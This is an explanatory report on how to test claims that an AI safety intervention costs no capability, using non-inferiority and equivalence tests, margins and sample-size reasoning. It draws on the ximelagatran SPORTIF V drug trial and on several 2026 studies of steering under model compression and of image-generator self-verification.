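# Showing that a safety intervention costs no capability: margins, equivalence tests and sample sizes

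## What a claim of no capability cost says and what could support it

A safety intervention is a change a developer makes to an AI model or its deployment to reduce harm. Safety training adjusts the model's weights so that it declines dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate model that screens conversations and blocks those that look harmful. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. Any of these can make the model worse at ordinary work, a loss researchers call the "alignment tax".

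Developers often report that a safety intervention reduces capability negligibly or not at all. They usually support this with a table of benchmark scores with and without the intervention, in which no drop is statistically significant. Drug makers have long faced a similar problem. A new drug may be cheaper or gentler than the standard one, and its maker wants to show that patients lose little by switching. Clinical statisticians have worked for about four decades on how to support such a claim, and most of their methods also apply to language models.

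A claim that a safety intervention does not reduce capability needs to define capability before any statistical test. Capability is what a model can do when it attempts a task, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves. Helpfulness is what a user gets, which also depends on whether the model attempts the task. A classifier that blocks some harmless chemistry questions makes the product less helpful without changing the underlying model's capability. Safety training could reduce capability with little effect on helpfulness, for example by making the model worse at long calculations that few users request. A single accuracy figure can conflate capability and helpfulness, because one analysis may count refusals as wrong answers while another excludes them.

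### What a non-significant drop leaves open

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 benchmark questions correctly before safety training (the baseline) and 79% afterward. The observed difference, the new score minus the baseline, is −1 percentage point.

If the two scores come from independent samples, the standard error of that difference is √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.79 × 0.21/500), or about 2.55 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from about −6 to +4 points. The ordinary significance test gives a p value of about 0.70, so the developer can truthfully write that there was no significant drop.

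The same data are compatible with a loss of five points, which would raise the failure rate from 20% to 25%. If safety training had lowered the score by three points, two samples of this size would have shown a significant difference only about 20% of the time, and for a five-point loss, slightly less than half the time.

Developers usually put the same questions to both versions, and comparing the answers question by question can narrow the interval a good deal. The calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent is the simplest, and often the only one a reader can reconstruct from two published percentages. It accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against counting many observations from one run as independent replications. Five hundred answers from one trained model are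 evidence about that model, but only weak evidence about what the same training recipe would produce a second time.

Medical researchers made the same mistake for years. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With that sample, the trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, about the same as its chance of a significant result if the treatments did not differ at all. They concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

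Altman and Bland's other example is more relevant to tables of benchmarks. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five found a statistically significant effect, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Similarly, a safety intervention can cause a real loss of capability even if a table shows only small benchmark drops, none of them significant.

Surveys in medicine and economics have found that this error is common. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67%, the investigators claimed equivalence after a non-significant test for superiority, and only 23% used a suitable test with a boundary fixed in advance. Fitzgerald, in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, found that over 72% of abstracts reporting statistically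 insignificant findings in top economics journals claimed that there was no meaningful relationship.

A developer who wants to show that a dangerous capability is absent faces the same problem in the opposite direction. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided test that the model's true success rate lies below a safety threshold. They found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Zero successes in 100 independent attempts, for example, rule out only success rates of about 3% or more at the 5% level.

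### Three null hypotheses

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data may contradict. Rejecting the null carries a known error rate. Failing to reject it carries no such guarantee, so anyone who wants to demonstrate something has to put its opposite in the null. Write d for the true difference, new minus baseline, and m for the margin, the largest loss that would still be acceptable. The developer declares m before seeing the data. Three tests are then possible:

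- The ordinary test has the null d = 0. Rejecting it shows that the two versions differ.
- The non-inferiority test has the null d ≤ −m, a loss of m or more. Rejecting it shows that any loss is smaller than the margin.
- The equivalence test has the null d ≤ −m or d ≥ m, a difference of at least m in either direction. Rejecting it shows that d lies strictly between −m and m.

Showing that d is exactly zero would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* explains, so investigators choose a margin instead. A testable version of "no capability cost" is therefore a claim such as "this intervention lowers the benchmark score by less than three points". Statistics cannot determine how many points matter, because that depends on what users need and what the intervention achieves.

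Sources use the same logic but subtract in different orders. Penn State's *Statistical Inference*, a course text, subtracts the standard treatment from the new one, as this report does. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, subtracts the test treatment from the control, so a loss is positive and the upper end of the interval is compared with the margin.

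Non-inferiority is the natural choice for most capability claims, since nobody objects if safety training improves a model's mathematics. The FDA makes the same distinction for drugs, treating a new drug that beats the control as non-inferior but not equivalent. Equivalence testing is appropriate when a developer claims that an intervention leaves a score unchanged, or would worry about a rise as much as a fall, as on a test of writing malicious software.

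The standard equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set it out while working as a statistician at the FDA, where the practical question was whether two formulations of a drug delivered the same amount of it to the blood. TOST splits the equivalence null into its two halves and tests each one. With d̂ for the observed difference and SE for its standard error, the two statistics are

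t₁ = (d̂ + m) / SE and t₂ = (m − d̂) / SE.

The analyst declares equivalence only if t₁ and t₂ both exceed the one-sided critical value, which is 1.645 for a large sample at the 5% level. Non-inferiority requires only that t₁ exceed it. In the 500-question example with a margin of three points, t₁ = (−1 + 3)/2.55, or about 0.78, and t₂ = (3 + 1)/2.55, or about 1.57. Both are below 1.645, so the developer has shown neither equivalence nor non-inferiority.

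TOST is now routine in drug regulation. It has become more common in psychology and medicine, according to the University of Oxford, but many of the life and natural sciences still make little use of it.

### Reading the verdict off a confidence interval

All three tests can be done graphically. The rule in *Null regions* is to mark the region of values that the null hypothesis covers and reject the null if the confidence interval falls entirely outside that region. If any part of the interval overlaps the region, the result is inconclusive. For non-inferiority, the region is everything from −m downwards, so only the lower end of the interval matters. For equivalence, the whole interval must fit between −m and m.

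The interval's confidence level sets the error rate. A two-sided 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error beyond each end. Non-inferiority uses only one end, so it is a one-sided test at 5%. Equivalence uses both ends, but its error rate is still at most 5%, not 10%, because the true difference cannot be at both edges of the margin at once. If d is exactly −m, a false declaration of equivalence requires the lower test to reject wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time. Schuirmann states the general rule that TOST at level α matches a 1 − 2α confidence interval.

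Drug regulators usually set a stricter standard. The FDA judges non-inferiority by a two-sided 95% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, because a false conclusion could put an ineffective drug on the market. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's medicines agency, applies the same interval and error rate to both non-inferiority and equivalence. Generic drugs are an exception. For these, the FDA accepts a 90% interval for the ratio of the two products' average blood levels, and the whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%.

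The choice of significance level can determine whether a developer passes. In the 500-question example, the 90% interval runs from about −5.2 to +3.2 points and the 95% interval from about −6.0 to +4.0. A developer with a margin of 5.5 points would pass at the 5% level and fail at 2.5%. Either level is defensible if the developer fixes both it and the margin in advance, since a developer who has seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to pass.

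The table sets out five possible results as 95% intervals, with a margin of three points.

| Interval for d, in points | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority | Equivalence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to +5 | Significant gain | Shown | Not shown | Better than baseline |
| −2 to +2 | No significant difference | Shown | Shown | Non-inferior |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Significant loss | Shown | Shown | Non-inferior, yet worse than baseline |
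| −6 to +4 | No significant difference | Not shown | Not shown | Inconclusive |
| −8 to −4 | Significant loss | Not shown | Not shown | Worse by more than the margin |

The ordinary test finds no significant difference whether the interval runs from −2 to +2 or from −6 to +4, because both include zero. The narrower interval rules out every loss the developer called unacceptable, while the wider one leaves open losses of up to six points, twice the margin. Readers can't tell these two results apart if a report mentions only significance.

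The interval from −2.5 to −0.5 tends to surprise readers most. It lies wholly below zero, so the new version is worse, and wholly above −3, so the loss is within what the developer had agreed to accept. The FDA illustrates the same case and describes the test drug as inferior to the control even though it meets the standard. A developer with this result may say that the loss from the intervention is less than three points, but not that there is no loss.

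An interval from −5 to −1 would show a loss but not whether the loss exceeds the margin, so it would also be inconclusive. Failing a non-inferiority test therefore doesn't prove that the loss is unacceptable. To prove that, the entire interval must be below −m, like the last one in the table. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) describe three-sided testing, which checks in a single analysis whether a difference is below, within or above the margins. They say that testing for all three outcomes doesn't raise error rates or reduce power.

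### The two errors, and who pays for them

A non-inferiority test can wrongly clear an intervention that lowers capability by m or more. Users and businesses that build on the model then get a worse product along with an assurance that it is no worse. The significance level caps the risk of this error at 5% or 2.5%.

The opposite mistake is to withhold clearance from a harmless intervention. This first burdens the developer with further testing or a delayed release. If the developer then drops the intervention, the people it would have protected lose that protection. The chance of avoiding this mistake is the test's power, which is the probability that the test clears the intervention when the true difference has a stated value. For non-inferiority tests, analysts often state power for a true difference of zero.

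The ordinary test reverses these roles. Its significance level limits the chance of reporting a loss that does not exist, while the chance of missing a real loss depends on the sample size, which few benchmark tables report. A developer who relies on "no significant drop" has therefore not limited the chance of missing a loss that would hurt its users.

Low power can also prevent an honest developer from showing that an intervention causes no capability loss. Suppose the intervention leaves true accuracy unchanged at 80%, and the developer tests 500 independent questions per version against a margin of three points. The non-inferiority test would succeed about 32% of the time at the 5% level and about 22% at the 2.5% level. The equivalence test could never succeed, because the 90% interval would extend about 4.2 points to each side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit between −3 and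 +3.

Schuirmann wanted a test to behave this way, arguing that an inadequate study should have no chance of concluding equivalence. He therefore objected to a rival procedure by Hauck and Anderson, which uses the difference between the two one-sided p values as the p value for equivalence. A study with one-sided p values of 0.44 and 0.40 establishes neither bound, yet its p value for equivalence under that procedure is 0.04. TOST uses the larger of the two, 0.44. Schuirmann conceded that the rival procedure had advantages for studies of moderately low precision, where TOST is stricter than it needs to be.

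### Why a power calculation cannot rescue the ordinary test

Schuirmann showed that adding a statement about power to the ordinary test, which he called the power approach, gives perverse results. The approach was common in drug studies in the 1980s. Analysts declared two formulations equivalent if the difference was not significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin.

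His example has a margin of 20 units and a small study with 10 degrees of freedom. If the observed difference is 10 units with a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is adequate, so the analyst declares equivalence. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant, so the analyst cannot declare equivalence even though the estimate is more precise. TOST sensibly declares equivalence when the standard error is 2 and reaches no conclusion when it is 6.

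The power approach also fails to control the error that matters, which is wrongly declaring equivalence. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum chance of this error was about 6% with 10 degrees of freedom and 12% with 100, and that it would approach 20% in still larger studies. In very precise studies, the approach can instead fail to declare equivalence when the true difference is within the margin and therefore acceptable. When the margin was eight standard errors wide, the chance of declaring equivalence was almost zero for a true difference of about 60% of the margin. This gives developers an incentive to use small benchmarks, because a small, tolerable drop in capability will be statistically significant on a large benchmark but probably not on a small one.

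Another version of the repair is to find no significant drop, then compute the power the test would have had if the true difference equalled the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, listed 19 journals that had carried articles in favour of power calculations after the experiment, and showed that this "observed power" adds nothing to the p value. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with observed statistic z, observed power is 1 − Φ(1.645 − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The p value is 1 − Φ(z), so each number determines the other. A result at p = 0.05, for example, always has an observed power of 50%. In the 500-question example, the two-sided version is about 7%, which restates the p value of 0.70.

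Of two non-significant results, the one with higher observed power is closer to significance, so it is stronger evidence that a difference exists. Advocates of calculating observed power misread it as stronger evidence of no difference.

Hoenig and Heisey extend the objection to power computed after the experiment for a loss of some chosen size. In their example, an estimate of 2 has a standard error of 1.0255. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result is not significant and a true value of 4 is compatible with the data. Yet the computed power to detect a true value of 4 is about 97%, and an analyst who trusted that figure would conclude that the data rule out 4. They advise reporting the confidence interval or running an equivalence test.

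Some statisticians think that the warning is applied too broadly. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power analysis after data collection is not automatically invalid, and that critics are too lenient towards calculations made beforehand. The argument has some merit. The one-in-five chance of detecting a three-point loss with 500 questions is calculated from the design and a stated loss, so it is the same whether someone works it out before the evaluation or a year later. Such a low chance is a fair criticism of the test and a good reason to plan a larger one. Once the scores are in, though, they rule out only the losses outside the confidence interval, and a power calculation cannot rule out any others.

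## A stroke-prevention trial that passed one margin and failed another

People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, are prone to blood clots that can cause a stroke. Warfarin prevents most of these strokes, but patients who take it need regular blood tests and dose changes. Around 2000, AstraZeneca was developing ximelagatran, a pill taken at a fixed dose without monitoring. Giving half the patients a placebo would have been unethical when an effective drug existed, so the company tested ximelagatran for non-inferiority to warfarin. One of the two large trials, SPORTIF V, met the margin its investigators had declared but failed to meet the margin that the FDA derived from older warfarin trials.

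### What the trial found

*Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* (2005) reports a double-blind trial at 409 North American sites. The investigators randomly assigned 3,922 patients to one of the two drugs and followed them for an average of 20 months. They counted strokes and clots that blocked arteries elsewhere in the body. Their margin was an event rate 2 percentage points a year above warfarin's.

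Eighty-eight patients had an event. The rate was 1.6% a year with ximelagatran and 1.2% with warfarin, a difference of 0.45 points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 1.03. Because the trial counted harms, a positive difference means ximelagatran did worse. The upper limit of the interval was about half the margin, and the non-inferiority test gave a p value below 0.001. The investigators concluded that the trial had established ximelagatran's efficacy, although signs of liver damage needed further study.

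The result looks worse as a ratio of the two rates than as a difference. Public Citizen's *Testimony on Ximelagatran (Exanta)*, a consumer group's submission to the FDA's advisers, gives the unrounded rates as 1.61% on ximelagatran and 1.16% on warfarin. Their ratio is 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.12, so the trial did not rule out that patients on ximelagatran have twice as many strokes as patients on warfarin. The intervals for the ratio and the difference come from the same 88 events, about 51 on ximelagatran and 37 on warfarin.

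### How the FDA builds a margin

The FDA uses SPORTIF V as a worked example in its guidance. The calculation assesses whether the new drug works at all, which a trial without a placebo group cannot test directly.

1. The FDA pooled six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin, published between 1989 and 1993. It used a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the drug's true effect to vary between trials. Patients on warfarin had 0.361 times as many events as patients on placebo, with a 95% interval from 0.248 to 0.527.
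2. It took the end of that interval least favourable to warfarin, 0.527, which is a 47% reduction in events. Turned round, 1/0.527 = 1.898, so a drug with no effect would produce about 1.9 times as many events as warfarin. This figure is M1, the whole effect that the FDA is willing to credit to the established drug.
3. It then required the new drug to preserve half of that effect. Ratios multiply, so the FDA halved the effect on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to taking a square root: √1.898 = 1.378. This is M2, the largest loss that would be clinically acceptable.

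To pass, ximelagatran needed an upper limit below M2 (1.378), but its upper limit was 2.12, which also exceeded M1. The observed ratio of 1.39 was itself slightly above M2, so a much larger trial with the same ratio would also have failed.

The FDA's argument for M2 is ethical. Investigators leave out a placebo because the established drug gives patients an important benefit, so approving a replacement that loses most of that benefit would make little sense. The choice of one half is less principled. It is the usual practice in trials of heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA acknowledges that a stricter requirement would often make trials impractically large. The agency is therefore more flexible about M2 than about M1. It might accept a drug whose trial ruled out a loss of 52% of the effect instead of the planned 50%, but would rarely accept one whose trial failed to rule out M1.

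EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to M2 in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft. It argued that beating a notional placebo should be enough, as it is in placebo-controlled trials, and that the fraction of the effect to be preserved is subjective and often poorly understood. The objection is reasonable if the only purpose is to show that a drug works. It is weak for a capability claim, because nobody doubts that a model retains some ability after safety training, and the dispute is over how much loss is acceptable.

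SPORTIF V's failure against M1 was narrower than its failure against M2, and the M1 failure depends on the method used. The FDA also describes a synthesis method, which combines the old and new trials in a single test. This method uses a standard error of √(SE_H² + SE_N²), where SE_H is the standard error from the historical trials and SE_N is the one from the new trial. The fixed-margin method is equivalent to using SE_H + SE_N, which is larger. To pass, the test statistic must fall below −1.96. For preserving half of warfarin's effect, the FDA obtained −0.789 by synthesis and −0.618 by the fixed margin, neither of which is close to that threshold.

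The same inputs can test whether ximelagatran had any effect. The synthesis method gives a test statistic of about −2.60, a clear pass, and the fixed-margin method gives −1.87, a near miss. AstraZeneca's *EXANTA® (ximelagatran) Tablets NDA 21-686 FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2004) reports a similar indirect comparison, in which ximelagatran reduced events by 50% relative to placebo, with an interval from 17% to 70%. So ximelagatran probably prevented strokes, but SPORTIF V did not show that it kept half of warfarin's benefit.

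### Why two points was too wide

The two-point margin looked less generous when AstraZeneca planned the trial, because the company assumed, according to Public Citizen, that 3.1% of patients on warfarin would have an event each year. The actual rate was 1.16%. The table converts the FDA's ratios into percentage points a year at both rates.

| Quantity, in points a year | Warfarin rate of 3.1% (assumed) | Warfarin rate of 1.16% (observed) |
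|---|---|---|
| Warfarin's benefit, best estimate | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Warfarin's benefit, conservative (M1) | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Acceptable loss (M2) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Margin declared for SPORTIF V | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At the observed rate, the expected placebo rate was 3.2% a year (1.16/0.361), so warfarin was preventing about two events per 100 patients a year. A margin of two points allowed ximelagatran to lose all of that benefit. The margin was almost twice the conservative estimate of warfarin's benefit, so meeting it would not by itself show that ximelagatran had any effect. At the assumed rate, the margin would have been smaller than M1 but still well above M2.

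A low event rate also makes a fixed margin easier to meet, because the standard error of a difference between two small rates shrinks as the rates fall. With the same number of patients and a rate of 3.1% in both groups, the standard error would have been about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.30 in the trial. But the ratio of the two rates becomes less certain, because it is based on fewer events. The unexpectedly low event rate in SPORTIF V therefore made the trial's own test easier to pass and the FDA's harder.

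The choice between a difference and a ratio depends on which is likely to stay constant across groups of patients. In the six warfarin trials, the absolute benefit ranged from 1.6 to 9.2 points a year, and the largest benefit came from a trial that enrolled only patients with a recent stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack. The ratio varied less. It was between 0.21 and 0.41 in five trials and 0.65 in the other, which stopped early.

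After reteplase, the FDA switched from absolute differences to ratios when setting margins for clot-dissolving drugs. For reteplase, it had taken the conservative estimate of an older drug's benefit, 2.1 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and halved it to get a margin of 1.05 points. But deaths among untreated patients were falling, so the same proportional benefit would save fewer lives per 100 patients in later trials. In the guidance's next example, the tenecteplase trial had to rule out a 14% relative increase in deaths, and it did so because the upper limit on the increase was 10.4%.

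### The dispute over ximelagatran

The FDA's reviewers had criticised the margin before the trial report appeared. The Pharma Letter's *FDA panel document notes concerns on Exanta safety and efficacy* (2004) reports that they considered two points too liberal because a drug half as effective as warfarin could pass. Public Citizen quotes the medical reviewer as saying that the agency had not agreed to this margin.

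In a second AstraZeneca trial, SPORTIF III, the estimate instead favored ximelagatran. Patients taking it had 0.71 times as many events as those on warfarin, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.06. In a letter titled *Trials and Tribulations of Noninferiority: The Ximelagatran Experience* (2006), SPORTIF investigators complain that critics neglected this trial and the pooled results.

The complaint has some merit. An ordinary pooling of the two trials, which assumes the same true ratio in both, gives 0.97 with an interval from 0.73 to 1.30, whose upper limit is below M2. But the trials' results differ by more than chance would readily explain. A random-effects pooling, the kind the FDA applied to the warfarin trials, has an upper limit of about 1.9, which is above M2. SPORTIF III was also open-label (patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug), although the committee that judged the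 events did not know. The FDA's statistical reviewer considered the double-blind trial more reliable.

Besides the problem with the margin, ximelagatran raised safety concerns. In SPORTIF V, 6.0% of patients on the drug had a liver enzyme at more than three times the normal limit, and one died of documented liver disease. The FDA's advisory committee voted 11–1 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks for stroke prevention, according to BioCentury's *Exanta strikes out* (2004). Healio (2004) attributes the panel's rejection to safety. The FDA declined to approve the drug in October 2004.

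### What the comparison takes for granted

The FDA's calculation takes warfarin's effect from trials about a decade older than SPORTIF V. It is valid only if warfarin would have had a similar effect in the new trial, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. Changes in patients, other treatments or the definition of an event can make that assumption false. In SPORTIF V, 81% of patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 32% to 55% in the older trials. The FDA found the steady ratios reassuring, but the new trial had no placebo group, so its data could not confirm the assumption.

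A related requirement is assay sensitivity, the ability of a test to detect a real loss. Two drugs can produce similar results because both work or because neither does. Even well-run trials of treatments for depression, anxiety and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. If a new antidepressant performs about as well as an old one in such a trial, it may be only because neither had much effect on those patients. There is some evidence that SPORTIF V had assay sensitivity. Patients on warfarin were within the target range for blood clotting 68% of the time, at the top of the 35% to 68% that AstraZeneca cites for treated patients generally, so poor warfarin treatment did not make ximelagatran look better than it was.

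Careless work usually makes two treatments look more alike. If patients stop taking their pills, or doctors misdiagnose strokes in both groups, the observed difference tends to shrink towards zero. This makes an ordinary trial less likely to succeed, which gives investigators a reason to be careful, but it can make a non-inferiority trial succeed.

The same thing can happen in a benchmark. Suppose safety training lowers a model's true accuracy from 80% to 76.5%, and the margin is three points. The scoring script fails to read one in five answers from each version and marks them wrong. The expected scores become 64% and 61.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. With enough questions, the developer would show non-inferiority for an intervention that should have failed. Adding more questions does not correct the error, because it only makes the estimate of the 2.8-point loss more precise.

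The EMA recommends that the protocol set out how assay sensitivity will be checked. In a trial without a placebo, the check includes comparing the established drug's results, the patients, the missing data and the departures from protocol with those of earlier trials. If the established drug's results differ from what the investigators assumed, as the warfarin rate did in SPORTIF V, the declared margin may no longer be appropriate.

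### Decline across successive comparisons

If ximelagatran had passed and become the standard treatment, the next drug's maker could have compared its product with ximelagatran instead of warfarin. If each drug were worse than its comparator by the full M2 margin, the second would have 1.378 × 1.378 ≈ 1.898 times as many events as warfarin, which is M1. Two approvals would then have used up all the benefit that the FDA was willing to credit to warfarin, even though each drug was acceptably close to the one before, a problem statisticians call biocreep.

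Recalculating the margin for each new drug slows the decline but does not stop it. If each new drug preserves half of its predecessor's effect, the third new drug keeps an eighth of the original effect. To show relative efficacy, EMA advises comparing a new drug with the most appropriate treatment, usually the best one available, which limits how far efficacy can fall.

Language models are more exposed to this problem because developers can update them many times a year. Suppose each update lowers true accuracy by one point, the margin is three points and the standard error of each comparison is 0.6 points. Each update then passes at the 5% level about 95% of the time. Five updates in a row would all pass about 80% of the time, leaving the model five points below where it started. A stricter significance level would do little to prevent this, because no single update needs to be near the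 margin.

A developer who keeps the original model can easily remedy this by testing each new version against its immediate predecessor and also against the original, with a margin for the total loss. Drug makers can rarely do the same, because they would have to add another group of patients to the trial.

### What carries over to language models

A developer can run a model with and without a safety intervention on the same questions. This comparison needs no historical placebo effect and no M1. The developer can also measure the baseline's accuracy before setting the margin, whereas AstraZeneca had to guess warfarin's event rate. In EMA's terms, the claim is about relative efficacy, so the margin should be based on how large a loss would matter to the people affected.

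A developer who takes the baseline score from an old report is again relying on the constancy assumption. A change in the prompt, the scoring script or the limit on answer length can shift a score by as much as the intervention does. Running both versions together under the same settings avoids this problem. Even then, the comparison may lack assay sensitivity, because a benchmark can be too easy or too noisy to show a real loss. Developers can check for this by including a positive control, a version known to be worse, without the risk to patients that a worse treatment would pose in a clinical trial.

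Capability benchmarks have almost the same problem as SPORTIF V's margin. About 98.8% of the trial's warfarin patients got through a year without an event, which is like a model scoring 98.8% on a benchmark. When a score is that high, losing a few points multiplies the number of failures. The table shows what a two-point loss means at different baselines. The last column gives the approximate number of questions needed per version for 80% power at the 5% level, if the true difference is zero and the two samples are independent.

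| Baseline accuracy | Error rate before and after | Increase in errors | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% to 52% | 4% | 7,700 |
| 80% | 20% to 22% | 10% | 4,900 |
| 95% | 5% to 7% | 40% | 1,500 |
| 99% | 1% to 3% | 200% | 300 |

A fixed two-point margin is therefore easiest to meet where it allows the largest relative increase in errors. This gives a developer who wants a favorable result a reason to choose benchmarks that the model has nearly mastered.

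A relative margin corrects this but can require many more questions. Limiting the increase in errors to 10% means a margin of two points at 80% accuracy but only half a point at 95%, where the test would need about 23,500 questions per version. Even with a question-by-question comparison, the available benchmark may sometimes have too few questions to support the claim.

Near the bottom of the scale, an absolute margin is misleading for a different reason. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%. A model that scores 30% is five points above guessing, so a three-point margin would let it lose more than half of that advantage. Guessing is equivalent to the placebo here, and it is again useful to ask, as the FDA does, what fraction of the effect survives.

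Whether an absolute or a relative margin is more suitable depends on the task. Users who must check every answer anyway may care about the number of extra errors per 100 questions, which an absolute margin expresses directly. When a model runs unattended, its error rate may determine how often someone has to step in, so a 40% increase could be a problem even if it is only two percentage points. A developer can declare both margins and require the intervention to meet the stricter one.

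Regulators disagree about whether other benefits can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a larger M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. In its 2025 draft, EMA does not accept assumed advantages as a reason to widen the margin at the planning stage. It prefers that investigators demonstrate the advantage separately and weigh it against any loss afterwards. EMA's position suits safety interventions better, because a developer who widens the margin in the expectation that an intervention will reduce harm may end up with a less capable model that is no safer.

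EMA also says that preserving a fixed fraction of an effect does not justify a margin clinically unless someone has considered what losing the rest would mean for patients. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a loss that matters, investigators should say so instead of choosing a margin they can meet. The draft would replace European guidance from 2000 and 2005, and it refers readers to existing international texts on trial statistics, estimands and the choice of control. The public consultation has closed, but the agency's web page, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still lists the document as a draft.

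## How studies from 2026 chose their margins

AI developers usually have no regulator to object to their margins, whereas the FDA's reviewers objected to the two-point margin in SPORTIF V. During 2026, researchers published many equivalence and non-inferiority tests of AI models, with margins from two to ten percentage points. Most of these studies concern compression, image generation or product quality, not safety interventions. The researchers still had to decide how large a loss was acceptable, and they gave very different reasons for their choices.

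### Three points, declared early and never explained

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, asked whether steering reduces capability more in a compressed model than in the original. They steered the sentiment of three open-weight models at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. For each version, they found the steering strength that produced a matched change in sentiment, then measured how far accuracy fell on 200 grade-school math problems. They subtracted the fall in accuracy in the 16-bit model from the fall in the compressed model, so a positive result means that steering reduced accuracy more in the compressed model.

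The study used a margin of three accuracy points in either direction. The researchers locked it on 29 June 2026, about two weeks before they first looked at the results, but gave no reason for choosing three. They later found that their scoring script had marked 1,644 correct answers wrong. Because the margin was already locked, they could rescore everything without anyone suspecting that they had adjusted it to fit the results.

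Their plan allowed three verdicts, read from a 90% confidence interval:

- Equivalent, if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3.
- Meaningfully worse, if the whole interval lies above +3.
- Inconclusive, in every other case.

The rule prevents an author from presenting a wide interval as a favorable result. Its one gap is that it has no category for a clear improvement. An interval from −8 to −4 would count as inconclusive, even though it would mean that compression greatly reduced the capability lost to steering.

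| Model | 8-bit minus 16-bit cost, points (90% interval) | 4-bit minus 16-bit cost, points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| Three models pooled | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

All six single-model results are inconclusive. The authors expected this, because their power analysis had shown that testing one model on a realistic number of problems had almost no chance of demonstrating equivalence. Pooling the models narrows the interval, and the pooled 8-bit result is classed as equivalent. The authors call this result descriptive, because their confirmatory test requires twelve combinations of model and behaviour and they had three.

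Pooling makes sense only if the models broadly agree, so under the plan a pooled estimate counted as confirmatory only if I² was below 50% and τ was at most 5.8 points. I² is the share of the variation between models that chance does not explain, and τ is the estimated standard deviation of the true differences between models. The 8-bit results met both conditions, with I² and τ at zero. The 4-bit results failed, with an I² of 81%, because the capability loss from steering fell sharply in Mistral but rose slightly in the other two models. The average of −1.7 therefore describes none of the three well.

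The 5.8-point limit on τ is too generous to use alone, because it is almost twice the margin and would permit pooling models whose true results differ by more than the authors consider acceptable. Here, the limit on I² determined whether the models could be pooled. The authors acknowledge, however, that three models are too few to estimate either quantity precisely.

Mistral's result also shows that a margin can be applied to the wrong quantity. Before any steering, 4-bit compression lowered Mistral's accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. The comparison leaves out this 18-point loss because it measures how much steering lowers each version's accuracy from that version's own unsteered score. Steering may appear to do less damage in the 4-bit model partly because that model has less accuracy left to lose. Bhandari and Wade report the baseline loss prominently and warn that equivalence at matched effect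 can coexist with serious degradation.

Three points is also large relative to the drops being compared. Steering lowered the 16-bit models' scores by two to five points. Where the drop was two points, compression could more than double it and still fall within the margin.

### Half of another method's gain

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) derived their margin from a formula. They studied image generators that can also judge how well an image matches a prompt. When such a model trains on its own judgements, the scores it gives itself rise while outside measures of quality fall. Their fix is to send a small fraction of images to outside scorers during training. They asked whether this works as well as having a separate model judge every image.

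Their margin is the larger of two quantities. One is half the difference in score between the comparator, which judges every image, and a model trained only on its own judgements. The other is a floor of twice the standard error of the original model's score. They defined this formula before comparing any version of the repair with the comparator. A version had to pass on two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. Half the difference was larger than the floor in all four combinations of generator and benchmark.

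The FDA's approach to ximelagatran was to preserve half of an established effect. What that half amounts to depends on the baseline used to measure the effect. Chen and Pan used a model that training had already damaged as their baseline, which makes the comparator's gain look larger. The table gives all scores out of 100.

| Generator and benchmark | Original model | Trained on own judgements | Comparator | Margin | Comparator's gain over original |
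|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE, GenEval | 49.5 | 44.9 | 56.0 | 5.55 | 6.5 |
| Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | 76.9 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 2.25 | 2.1 |
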